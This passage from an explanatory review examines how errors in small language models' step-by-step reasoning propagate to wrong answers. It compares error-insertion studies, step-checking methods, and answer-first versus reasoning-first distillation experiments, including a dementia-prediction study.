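The timing of the error also affected propagation, which fell from 33.5% for early alterations to 22.5% for late ones across all tasks. This is partly because more steps follow an early error and can use the wrong result. The size of the numerical error made little difference. On GSM8K, adding one to a number gave a propagation rate of 6.1%, and doubling it gave 5.9%.

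Llama showed the same main pattern at higher rates. Altered numbers propagated in about 12% of its GSM8K cases and 78% of its multistep arithmetic cases. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, had low rates everywhere, and they did not follow its accuracy. Jia and Mu credit training that encourages a model to check its work. Another possible reason is that they altered only the steps this model writes after its long thinking section. If that section stayed in the context, the model had a full solution to draw on. The result is also based on only 1,603 continuations.

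Jia and Mu used keyword rules and another language model as a judge to sort the continuations into the three outcomes. Two people also independently labelled 500 of Gemma's continuations. They agreed on every case of propagation, and their consensus matched the study's labels 96.2% of the time on whether the error had propagated, but only 76.0% of the time when all three outcomes were distinguished. Most of the mismatches were continuations that the study had labelled as self-correction although the model never referred to the error. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the share of bypasses among the correct continuations from 4% to 89%. The propagation rates are therefore much more trustworthy than the split between bypass and self-correction.

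The BBH rate is probably too high. Human labellers found that 14 of 35 BBH continuations marked as propagation by the scoring rule actually had correct answers. Most of these scoring errors occurred because the program had picked up a stray letter "A" as the answer. In a random sample of 25 BBH cases, the labellers marked 24% as propagation, while the study's labels gave 44%. The BBH rate was still higher than the rates for MMLU and GSM8K, and the scoring errors did not affect tasks with whole-number answers, such as multistep arithmetic.

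### Why the studies disagree about GSM8K

Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, it lost 35 points when a GSM8K solution contained a false equation, a robustness ratio of 0.64. Jia and Mu measured a propagation rate of 12.4% for the same model, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.88. Model size cannot explain this difference, though it may help explain why Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B did so much worse than Gemma-2-9B.

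A third experiment, reported in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), widens the disagreement. Each tested model wrote the first 100 tokens of a GSM8K solution. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted one error that would lead to a wrong answer if followed, and the tested model continued the solution. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 10.8% for Command R7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and from 90.8% to 12.1% for Gemma 2 27B.

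| | Aravindan and Kejriwal | Jia and Mu | Silver and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text altered | Reference solution | Model's own rationale | Model's own, or one by Llama 3.1 405B |
| Problems | 100 at random | Only those the model had solved in three or more steps | All 1,319 test problems |
| Alteration | One equation gets a false result | A rule changes a number or an operator | A model chooses an error that will matter |
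| Where the text stops | After the false equation, in the examples | After the altered step, at 25%, 50% or 75% | After about 100 tokens |

A model might follow a solution more readily if it didn't write it, or miss errors in it because the style is unfamiliar. Silver and colleagues tested this by also having the models continue from altered text written by Llama 3.1 405B. Command R7B scored 8.8% from Llama's text and 10.8% from its own, and the 12-billion-parameter Nemo scored 9.2% and 9.3%, respectively. The source of the text made almost no difference for small models. Human-written reference solutions might still have some effect, because they are terser than a model's.

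**Which problems count.** Jia and Mu kept only problems that the model had solved unaided. For Llama that was at most 55.3% of them, presumably the easier ones. Suppose 12.4% of altered rationales lead to a wrong answer on those problems. To reach the 39% of wrong answers that Aravindan and Kejriwal observed, the rate on the remaining problems would have to be about 72%:

0.553 × 0.124 + 0.447 × 0.72 ≈ 0.39

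This is high but possible, given Llama's rates on harder tasks. The same explanation fails for Gemma-2-9B, which solved 86.5% of its GSM8K problems. Even if every altered rationale on the other problems had led to a wrong answer, its accuracy would have been about 83%, far above the 12.1% that Silver and colleagues measured for a larger model of the same family.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Across 14 open models without special reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own reply. Completions from the models Aravindan and Kejriwal tested mention "the partial solution", which suggests that the altered text was in the user's message. If so, placement should have made Aravindan and Kejriwal's losses smaller than Jia and Mu's,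 not larger.

The most promising explanation seems to be what the alteration changes. Most of Jia and Mu's GSM8K alterations for Gemma swapped an operator, and only 2.6% of those propagated, compared with 8.6% when a number changed. Turning "5 + 3 = 8" into "5 − 3 = 8" leaves the correct result in place, so the next line can still use it. Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the result itself, so the last number before the cut was wrong. Silver and colleagues asked for an error that would affect later steps, and often got a whole line that was consistent with the error. One of their examples changes "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5" and the result from $3 to $8.

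In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had Qwen 2.5-3B read complete GSM8K solutions and then give an answer. When Garcia swapped operators and raised numbers by one throughout the last third of each solution, accuracy fell by 76 points. When the line stating the final answer was removed first, the same changes lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The model read these solutions instead of continuing them, so the result does not apply directly to tests in which a model continues the altered reasoning. It does show that a 3-billion-parameter model can seem highly sensitive or almost insensitive to errors on the same problems, depending on whether the text contains a wrong number it can copy.

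The results on multistep arithmetic are evidence against this explanation, because numerical alterations of the kind that had little effect on GSM8K propagated there in 64.5% of cases. If these alterations usually left the right result in place, they should have been mostly harmless on arithmetic too. Perhaps the model can recover more easily in a word problem because the question still states the quantities and what they stand for.

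One experiment could settle most of this. A tester would give Llama 3.1 8B one set of GSM8K problems, including some it cannot solve unaided, and apply both kinds of alteration to the reference solutions and to the model's own rationales. If the kind of alteration explains the conflict, losses should rise sharply whenever the result of an equation is wrong, whoever wrote the text. If the selection of problems explains it, the two studies' figures should converge once both cover only problems that Llama solves unaided. Aravindan and Kejriwal have released their results, so checking the second explanation would only require finding out which of their problems Llama solves unaided and recalculating the figures.

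### Choices that change the measured rate

The propagation rate measured by such a test depends on the test as well as the model, so a test meant to predict how a particular small model will behave in use should resemble that use. For a reasoning-first model, the altered text should be in the model's own reply, in the format it was trained to write. Tsui's results suggest that putting the text in the user's message will make the model look better at recovering from errors than it is.

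Later steps must also use the step that is altered. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, note that some of the numbers they altered may not have been used in later steps. Altering an unused number lowers the propagation rate without showing that the model can recover from an error. It is safer to alter the result of a calculation and check with a program that a later line of the original rationale uses that result.

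A judge model is a poor substitute for that check. Taşaltı and colleagues changed one intermediate number in each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answers alone. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, nearly the same as the 93%, 98% and 90% they accepted of the originals. For scoring, it is better to compare the final answer with the known one, and to read a sample by hand in case the program extracts the wrong text.

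The reasoning should be cut before any statement of the final answer. Garcia gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, while a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%. If the stated answer is left in, the test mostly measures copying. Jia and Mu had a similar problem when they inserted sentences like "It is definitively the case that the answer is X" into Llama's GSM8K rationales, because Llama wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases.

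Garcia also recommends running each problem with no rationale. If the model can answer from the question alone, a right answer after an altered step is weak evidence of how the model handles errors. This matters even on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B answered half the problems directly in Yamaguchi's experiment. Altering steps at several positions guards against another bias, since late errors propagated less often than early ones in Jia and Mu's data.

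Keeping only problems that the model solves makes the comparison cleaner, because every wrong answer after an alteration then replaces a correct one. It also removes the hardest problems, where errors seem to propagate most. A tester can report how often correct answers become wrong for solved problems, and the robustness ratio for all problems. For unsolved problems, the unaltered reasoning has to come from a reference solution.

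Even careful tests use errors that the model did not make itself. Silver and colleagues warn that their inserted errors were probably unlike anything the tested model would have written, which may have made them easier to spot. A model that writes 11 × 15 = 155 may do so because it assigns 155 a high probability, and that probability may be just as high when it checks. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. In this respect, tests with inserted errors probably understate how often a model's own errors propagate. But choosing only errors that are bound to affect the answer raises the measured rate, because some of the errors a model makes itself are harmless.

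## Tracing the errors a model makes by itself

A tester can trace what happens after the model's own mistakes, without inserting errors into the rationale. But the result, like Yamaguchi's propagation rate, mixes the effect of wrong steps with the difficulty of the problems.

### Checking each step

Suppose a model answers the carpet problem by writing "11 × 15 = 155" and then "155 − 16 = 139". Both lines are wrong compared with a reference solution, but the second follows correctly from the model's own earlier value, because 155 − 16 is 139. Checking each line against the model's earlier values separates new mistakes from inherited ones, which is why Sinha and colleagues scored their running totals that way.

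Step checking is most reliable when a program can compute every intermediate value. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps and asked for every intermediate result. Each step named an operation and two earlier values. A program took the first value the model wrote for each step and accepted it if it was within 0.1% of the result computed from the model's own earlier values. Missing values counted as errors. Ordinary prose reasoning is harder to check because testers have to rely on people or on judge models, and Taşaltı and colleagues found that judge models often overlook a wrong number.

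### A two-by-two table

Once each rationale is marked as clean or faulty, the tester can compare the marks with the answers. The table shows this comparison for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 55,000 of these procedures. Panda and colleagues report the 12.6% directly, and the other three inner cells can be calculated from their other rates.

| | Right answer | Wrong or missing answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
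| All steps correct | 26.1% | 4.8% | 30.9% |
| At least one step wrong or missing | 12.6% | 56.5% | 69.1% |
| Total | 38.7% | 61.3% | 100% |

The model answered correctly after 84% of clean rationales and 18% of faulty ones. Its propagation rate is 82% (56.5 / 69.1, from the middle row). The same calculation gives 73% for OpenThinker2-7B and 91% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

These rates are probably too high. Across the models whose steps could be checked, 29% of the incorrect results on 5-step procedures had no readable answer, rising to 43% on 95-step procedures. A model that breaks off halfway has failed without carrying a wrong step into an answer. Long procedures also give a model more chances to make a mistake and to break off, so the two failures would tend to occur together even if neither caused the other.

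### Chained and independent runs

A tester can get closer to the effect of the errors by running the same steps twice. In the chained run, the model builds on its own earlier results. In the independent run, it receives the correct result of every earlier step. Let e be the error rate at a given step when the inputs are correct, f the error rate when an input is wrong, and q the share of problems in which the model has already gone wrong. If those problems are otherwise no harder than the rest, then

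chained error rate = (1 − q)e + qf

chained error rate − independent error rate = q(f − e)

Taking the difference removes e, the step's own difficulty. But the difference can be small either because earlier errors are rare or because they do little harm.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on questions that combine four simpler ones. One of them asks which political party was founded in the home country of the author of *Candida* a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many different committees of three can be formed from seven people. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate that the number is 35, and finally pick Fine Gael. Without written reasoning, the models got the fourth step wrong 33.0% of the time in the chained run and 28.3% in the independent run. Earlier errors therefore added only 4.7 percentage points,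 and most failures at the fourth step were due to its own difficulty. The chained run alone would not have shown how much of the rise in errors towards the end came from propagation.

The averages in *Omanic* come mainly from large proprietary models. Asking these models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on the full question by 21.9 points when they could answer all four parts separately. When they got three parts wrong, step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference (−0.7 points).

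Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, found much larger effects in small models. Their tasks were chains of up to eight tool calls, which are requests that a model sends to an outside program. Each tool turned one number into another by a formula hidden from the model, and the model had to choose the next tool according to whether the current number was odd or even. They measured the share of correct calls with a corrected history, p, and with the model's own history, g, and defined the propagation loss as

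L = 1 − g/p

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Calls in the chain | Correct with corrected history (p) | Correct with own history (g) | Propagation loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.174 | 0.680 |

As the context grew longer, accuracy fell slowly when the history was corrected and collapsed when the model's own mistakes stayed in it. By comparison, the fourth step in *Omanic* has a propagation loss of only about 0.07 (1 − 0.670/0.717).

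Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. Noorain and colleagues first counted a call as correct only if it matched the reference chain, and by that rule none of the 869 calls made after an error was correct. This was practically guaranteed, because after one wrong call the model holds a number that is not in the reference chain, and the hidden formulas prevent it from working out the right one. The loss therefore shows how often the model had already gone wrong, and it would be the same whether or not the model tried to correct itself. In the carpet problem, however, the room's measurements remain in the question, so a model can recover.

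They then rescored the same outputs, accepting any call that followed correctly from the number the model held. Llama's success rate was now 15% lower after an error than before one, with a plausible range of 2% to 27%. This is a better estimate of how much an error disrupts later reasoning, and it is far smaller than the loss of 0.686 suggests. The success rate of the other small model with enough data, the 7-billion-parameter ALLaM-2, fell by 32%, but it tended to choose against the odd-even rule even before any error. It was hardly doing the task, so its result is poor evidence about propagation.

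### Why errors in the last step distort the results

An error in the last step cannot propagate, because no later step can use it. If errors were spread evenly across steps, half of them would fall in the last step of a two-step task, but only a sixth in a six-step task. Comparing chained and independent runs therefore understates propagation in short tasks, and in a one-step task the loss is zero for every model.

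Models also differ in where they make their errors. On chains of four calls, Llama 3.3 70B made six of its seven errors in the last call and seemed unaffected by propagation, but on chains of six calls its loss was 0.19. Seven errors are too few to establish a pattern, but the example shows why testers should try several chain lengths before calling a model robust.

The two-by-two table has the opposite bias. If the last line of a calculation is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too, and the case goes in the cell for faulty rationales with wrong answers, as if an error had propagated. To measure propagation, the tester should leave out rationales whose only error is in the last step.

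### Where the first error falls

Most of the models that Panda and colleagues tested typically made their first error 10% to 40% of the way through the procedure. On average, the models completed 88.8% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28.4% of a 95-step one.

It would be easy to conclude that early steps are especially risky, but a constant error rate gives almost the same figures. If a model gets each step right with probability s, the expected share of an n-step procedure completed before the first error is

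(s + s<sup>2</sup> + … + s<sup>n</sup>) / n

With an error rate of 3.5% per step (s = 0.965), this comes to 90% for 5 steps and 28% for 95 steps. The first error falls early mainly because a long procedure has many steps where an error can occur. The measured figures are averages over ten models of very different ability, so an individual model's error rate may still rise or fall during the procedure.

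The mix of first errors changed with length. Arithmetic slips were the most common throughout, but the share that better arithmetic alone would not prevent (using the wrong numbers, swapping them or skipping a step) rose from 22.5% to 36.3%.

The first visible error may also have an earlier cause. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes GPT-2 models trained on synthetic maths problems, in which a program can identify the first wrong step. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state, showed that many first errors occurred when that state wrongly marked a quantity as ready to compute or as needed for the answer. The probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote its first step.

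### What a bad start costs

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied early errors in long solutions to competition maths problems in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They sampled 64 solutions per question from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and treated everything before the first "Alternatively" as the first step, because that word often marks a change of approach. To judge the step, they ended the reasoning there and had the model answer. If that answer was wrong, the accuracy of the full solution was 40% lower on average. The correlation between the early and final results was 0.60, and Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern.

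This probably overstates how much an early mistake lowers accuracy. A first step can fail the test because it is unfinished rather than wrong, and one that passes has practically solved the problem already. Liao and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this comparison. They started eight models' reasoning with flawed first steps written by the 7-billion-parameter model, then compared the results with those of the same models starting afresh. Most lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, or two to six of the 53 questions. Even the best model solved fewer than half of the questions, which limited how far accuracy could fall.

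They also used the first step to save computing power. A common way to raise accuracy is to sample many solutions and take the most frequent answer. They stopped each of 64 solutions after 512 tokens, scored it with a process reward model, which is trained to rate steps of reasoning, and finished only the 16 with the highest scores. This took 28% of the tokens needed to finish all 64 for both models tested, while average accuracy over four benchmarks went from 41.2% to 41.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 67.8% to 68.9% for Qwen3-8B. Finishing any 16 of the 64 solutions would take 25% of the tokens, so the saving comes from finishing fewer solutions, and the scoring helps only if it picks better ones than chance would.

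### Right answers after wrong steps

Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025) provide an extreme case in *To Think or Not to Think*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on puzzles made of random words. A hidden rule joins the second halves of two words and shifts every letter by one place in the alphabet. The model must infer the rule from examples and apply it three times, writing two intermediate words and then the answer. Each model attempted 10,000 puzzles.

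| Model size | Right answers | Right answers with both intermediate words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 44 | 4.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 1,551 | 36.5% |
| 7 billion | 6,752 | about 80% |

In 72.7% of the smallest model's 44 right answers, both intermediate words were wrong. The answers were strings of letters far too long to guess, so the model probably didn't need the words it got wrong. The rule could combine any two of the words available so far, including those in the question, and in 40 of the 44 cases the answer did not depend on the first intermediate word. If the rule chose its words at random, we would expect this in only about two thirds of puzzles, so the model seems to have succeeded mainly on puzzles it could solve without its own intermediate steps.

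In about 30% of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers, both intermediate words were correct, so the error arose in the last step and did not propagate from an earlier one.

A later step can also hide an error. In a case from *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a model wrote 26047 where the correct value was 25913. The next line multiplied this number by 88, subtracted 96 and took the smaller of the result and −69, so the answer was −69 with either number.

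*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to mark which steps in long reasoning texts build on which others, and which are wrong. In reasoning models with 32 billion parameters or more, 79.6% of wrong steps had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that approach. Another 6.0% contributed to a right answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. These are shares of steps, so they are not comparable with a propagation rate, which is a share of rationales. A text with nine harmless errors and one that leads to a wrong answer counts as 10% by the first measure and as a full case of propagation by the second. A small student model that writes four lines of arithmetic also has far fewer abandoned steps in which an error could be harmless.

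### Accuracy as a sign of sound reasoning

Estimates of how often small models reach right answers by faulty reasoning vary widely. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 44% to 63% of right answers on GSM8K for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Yamaguchi's human annotations of Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark imply a rate below 1% (8 of 1,176 right answers). The models differ, but the definition of a flaw probably matters more. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* counts a rationale as flawed if it scores below 0.8 on a quality scale, even if none of its steps is false. Yamaguchi's figure may be too low if the annotators judged rationales mainly by the final number.

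Panda and colleagues' program found a rate between these two, with 29% to 35% of correct answers from Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the two 7-billion-parameter models above coming after at least one wrong or missing step. Some of these cases are harmless, because the model may have worked out a missing value without writing it down, and some procedures contain steps that the final result doesn't depend on.

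Accuracy is still informative, since the more accurate models in the word puzzles also had sounder reasoning behind their right answers. But a right answer is weak evidence for any particular step, especially if the model could have reached the answer without that step. This matters when a person will read the rationale, for example to learn a method or check a decision, and when developers use rationales for distillation. If they filtered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's rationales only by whether the answer was right, about a third of those they kept would have a wrong or missing step.

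## Fine-tuning a model in both orders and comparing the results

Whether answer-first training helps depends on how well a small model can learn to answer without writing out its reasoning first, which the tests described so far do not measure. A developer can measure it by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same examples, one with the reasoning before the answer and one with the answer first, and comparing how many test questions each copy gets right.

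### The recipe

1. Collect questions with known answers and split them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Have a teacher model write a rationale for every training question.
3. Build three training sets from the same questions: answer-only, reasoning-first and answer-first. Use the same rationales, word for word, in both orders.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each set, and repeat with several random seeds.
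5. Run every copy on the test set with the same decoding method, and score only the answer.

The answer-only copy helps explain why one order beats the other. If the reasoning-first copy scores below it, writing a rationale before answering did more harm than good. If the answer-first copy scores above it, training on the explanations helped, even though the model writes its answer before any explanation. Comparing only the two orders would not separate these effects.

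### Controls that can reverse the result

The learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the number of epochs (passes over the training data) can each matter more than the order of reasoning and answer. Ho and colleagues found that the best settings differed between datasets of similar size, and that accuracy often varied a lot from one epoch to the next. They recommend tuning on a separate validation set for each way of training.

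Results can depend heavily on the set-up, as they did on Date Understanding, a set of multiple-choice questions about working out dates. Ho and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used 258 training questions and 111 test questions, but got opposite results. Ho and colleagues' 6.7-billion-parameter student scored 14.41% after answer-only training, slightly below the 17% expected from guessing, and 60.36% after reasoning-first training. Chen and colleagues' GPT2-Large, with 774 million parameters, scored 62.16% after answer-only training and 36.03% after reasoning-first training.

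Training time may explain much of the reversal. Ho and colleagues trained that student through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which made four passes over the data by default, while Chen and colleagues made 20. Four passes over 258 very short answers may have taught the larger student almost nothing. Because one setting may suit one target and not another, "equal settings" should mean that the developer tries the same learning rates and numbers of epochs for each copy, then picks the best for each on the validation set.

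The size of the test set limits which differences mean anything. Let n be the number of test questions, b the number that only the answer-first copy gets right, and c the number that only the reasoning-first copy gets right. Then

difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n

typical difference by chance ≈ √(b + c) / n

If exactly one of the two copies is right on 100 out of 1,000 questions, chance typically produces a gap of about 1 percentage point, so a gap under 2 points is weak evidence. This calculation accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test. Training with a different seed also changes the model, which is why step 4 uses several seeds.

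Another variable to control is whether the teacher saw the answer before writing its rationales. Lee and colleagues' experiments showed that answer-aware rationales can badly damage a model that reasons first, so a comparison that uses only such rationales may put the reasoning-first copy at a disadvantage. Alternatively, the teacher can solve each question unaided, and only the rationales that reach the correct answer are kept, as Ho and colleagues did. Questions the teacher never solves must then be removed from all three training sets so that the copies learn from the same questions.

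Answer extraction can also favour one order. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the models gave more answers that a program could not read when reasoning first than when answering first. One model sometimes wrote "None of the options provided" instead of choosing an option. Fine-tuning removed most of these failures. A developer should still count unreadable answers separately, because they reflect a formatting problem rather than bad reasoning.

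### Twelve datasets, many with scores near the floor

Chen and colleagues, who first proposed answer-first distillation, trained GPT2-Large and the 700-million-parameter T5-Large on 12 datasets with rationales from GPT-3.5. All runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, and the answer had a weight of 0.35 in the loss in both orders. The table shows accuracy on four of the datasets.

| Dataset (test questions) | Student | Answer-only | Reasoning-first | Answer-first |
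|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (1,221) | GPT2-Large | 52.66% | 34.97% | 56.42% |
| | T5-Large | 69.53% | 49.63% | 70.59% |
| Date Understanding (111) | GPT2-Large | 62.16% | 36.03% | 67.56% |
| | T5-Large | 86.48% | 82.88% | 83.78% |
| StrategyQA (687) | GPT2-Large | 63.31% | 63.61% | 63.90% |
| | T5-Large | 63.46% | 58.22% | 64.91% |
| GSM8K (1,319) | GPT2-Large | 6.14% | 6.97% | 6.59% |
| | T5-Large | 5.45% | 5.53% | 5.91% |

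Answer-first training beat reasoning-first training in 19 of the 24 combinations of student and dataset, lost in three and tied in two. Many of these wins were by only a few questions. On StrategyQA, GPT2-Large got 439 questions right when it answered first and 437 when it reasoned first. On Date Understanding, answer-first training beat answer-only training by 5.4 points, which is six questions. Chen and colleagues report one accuracy per combination and no spread across seeds, so gaps of this size could easily disappear in a second run.

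The GSM8K scores are too low to show much about the effect of order, because a model that can rarely do the arithmetic gains little from writing it out. GPT2-Large solved 92 of the 1,319 problems (7%) when it reasoned first, 87 when it answered first and 81 after answer-only training. On the four other arithmetic datasets without answer options, neither student reached 25% in any of the three formats.

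On CommonsenseQA, GPT2-Large got 262 more questions right when it answered first than when it reasoned first, mostly because the reasoning-first copy did poorly. It scored almost 18 points below the answer-only copy, while the answer-first copy scored less than four points above the answer-only copy. Reasoning-first training did worse than answer-only training in 14 of the 24 combinations. Averaged over the 12 datasets, GPT2-Large scored 1.8 points higher with answer-first training than with answer-only training, and T5-Large scored 0.2 points lower.

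Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness of reasoning first to errors in the rationale, but they did not measure propagation, either by altering steps or by counting how many faulty rationales ended in wrong answers. They offer two sample outputs, one of which counts against their explanation. Asked whether a 2-euro coin would float across the Red Sea, the reasoning-first student wrote that the coin is pure silver and concluded that it would float. But its rationale opened with "Yes", before any of the false claims. The student had in effect answered first and then justified its answer, so those claims cannot have caused the error.

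This behaviour is unsurprising, because the teacher already knew the answers when it wrote the training rationales. The comparison therefore shows only that answer-first training works better with such rationales on these tasks. It does not show how a reasoning-first student would have done with rationales from a teacher that had to find the answers.

The datasets may also favour direct answers. Ho and colleagues, who made the splits, warn that many of the datasets follow templates, so a random split may not test reasoning properly. After answer-only training, T5-Large scored 86.48% on Date Understanding, while its much larger teacher scored 56.75% by reasoning. The student was trained on only 258 examples and probably learned patterns in the questions more than how to calculate dates. A model can use such patterns to answer without a rationale, and writing one only adds opportunities for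 error.

### When a "reasoning-first" rationale names the answer at once

Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two orders on larger student models and found a more consistent advantage for answering first. They tested GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) and Gemma-2B on three multiple-choice datasets: CommonsenseQA, the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA, and QuaRel, which asks for comparisons of physical quantities, such as which of two surfaces causes more friction.

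| Dataset | Student | Answer-only | Reasoning-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-2 XL | 63.11% | 67.20% | 70.92% |
| | Phi-1.5 | 67.77% | 70.83% | 72.56% |
| | Gemma-2B | 68.53% | 70.61% | 72.64% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-2 XL | 60.20% | 69.71% | 70.26% |
| | Phi-1.5 | 56.81% | 63.49% | 72.49% |
| | Gemma-2B | 58.15% | 65.85% | 68.93% |
| QuaRel | GPT-2 XL | 59.05% | 66.27% | 71.04% |
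| | Phi-1.5 | 76.82% | 79.99% | 81.36% |
| | Gemma-2B | 73.39% | 74.90% | 78.16% |

Answer-first training scored higher than reasoning-first training in all nine comparisons, by 3.3 points on average. Some of the gaps are small. On OpenBookQA, which has 500 test questions, a gap of 0.55 points is about three questions. Nine wins out of nine would be unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't, because all three students learned from the same rationales and answered the same test questions. Answer-first training also beat answer-only training by 8.3 points on average, much more than either of the two students in the twelve-dataset comparison gained.

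Here reasoning-first training also beat answer-only training every time. This is the opposite of the usual result for T5-Large and of both students' results on CommonsenseQA. If errors in the rationales had seriously harmed the answers, we would expect the reasoning-first students to do worse than students that wrote no rationale.

The wording of the rationales may explain the results. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, received each question with its correct answer and a few example rationales, all of which began with a phrase such as "The answer is B because". A reasoning-first student trained on rationales in this style names its choice in the fourth word, argues for it, and then repeats the letter as its final answer. It therefore has to choose an option directly from the question, just as the answer-first student does.

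So Wadhwa and colleagues mostly compared two ways of answering immediately, and their table provides little evidence about error propagation. The 3.3-point gap must have another cause. For instance, the reasoning-first student may sometimes change its answer during the explanation or run out of space before giving its final choice. The comparison with answer-only training is more informative because it shows that explanations can improve a student that does not need to write them.

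### The same rationales in both orders on medical records

Su and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on a practical task. Their models read a person's sex and a list of past diagnoses and risk factors, each with the age at which it was recorded, and predicted whether the person would develop dementia within five years. The average record listed only 17.7 of 1,167 possible items, and no single item was enough to predict the outcome. GPT-5.4 wrote the training rationales with access to each person's record and outcome.

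The main measure was ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It measures how well a model's risk scores separate people who developed the disease (cases) from people who did not (controls):

ROC-AUC = P(S<sub>case</sub> > S<sub>control</sub>) + ½ P(S<sub>case</sub> = S<sub>control</sub>)

S is the model's risk score for a randomly chosen person from each group. Suppose two cases have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three controls have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The case has the higher score in five of the six case-control pairs, so ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Su and colleagues calculated each score from the probabilities the model gave to the labels "1" and "0" when it wrote its prediction.

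The study varied the target format, the number of training examples (1,533 to 15,323), the learning rate, the base model (Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-8B) and the decoding method. Across the 504 configurations, mean ROC-AUC was 0.734 for answer-only training, 0.604 for reasoning-first training with free-form rationales and 0.592 for reasoning-first training with three-step rationales. All configurations were tested on the same 853 people. The 504 configurations come from only 72 fine-tuned models, each run with seven decoding settings, so the paper's extremely small p-values overstate the amount of independent evidence.

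Poor tuning does not explain the gap, since the best reasoning-first configuration scored 0.698, below the answer-only median of 0.755. The gap widened with more data. Going from the smallest to the largest training set raised the score by 0.065 for answer-only training and by 0.030 for reasoning-first training with free-form rationales.

However, part of the gap may come from the use of ROC-AUC as the measure. Answer-only models scored about 0.768 with greedy decoding but 0.615 with top-p sampling at a low temperature. Top-p sampling discards all but the most probable tokens, and at a low temperature it probably left only one of the two labels in many cases, which produces scores of exactly 0 or 1. People with the same score cannot be ranked against each other, so ROC-AUC falls even if the predicted labels stay the same. Reasoning-first models could lose fine distinctions in a similar way,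 because the rationale already supports one outcome before the model gives the label.

The predictions also got worse. In their best configurations, the answer-only model misclassified 124 of the 853 people and the reasoning-first model misclassified 198. Predicting "no dementia" for everyone would have misclassified 189. Of the 119 people whom only the answer-only model classified correctly, 77 were controls whom the reasoning-first model had flagged for weak signs such as smoking or a high body-mass index. The other 42 were cases it had dismissed because their records contained no dementia diagnosis. The missing diagnosis was not evidence against dementia, since the records stop before anyone's first dementia diagnosis.

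Su and colleagues then tested the order itself, using the same free-form rationales before and after the label. The table gives ROC-AUC.

| Model | Answer-only | Reasoning-first | Answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

Moving the label to the front raised ROC-AUC by 0.076 and 0.112. These gains are probably real, since each ROC-AUC value has a standard error of roughly 0.02 with 853 people in the test set. The advantages over answer-only training, 0.032 and 0.017, are less certain. For Qwen3-8B, answer-first training scored slightly lower than answer-only training (0.505 against 0.516) on PR-AUC, which penalises false alarms among the people with the highest scores.

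In the order test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.738 with reasoning first. This is higher than the best reasoning-first score in the main experiment, 0.698, so something besides the order must have differed between the two experiments. The order test is still a fair comparison if all three of its targets shared the same settings.

This experiment is the cleanest evidence that order matters for a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters, because both orders used identical text and the rationales contained useful information. Su and colleagues showed that the rationales were useful by putting five worked examples with rationales in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned, which raised mean ROC-AUC from 0.552 to 0.648. But the experiment does not separate propagation from the mismatch caused by rationales written with knowledge of the answer. Separating them would require repeating the experiment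 with rationales written by a teacher that had to predict the outcome itself.

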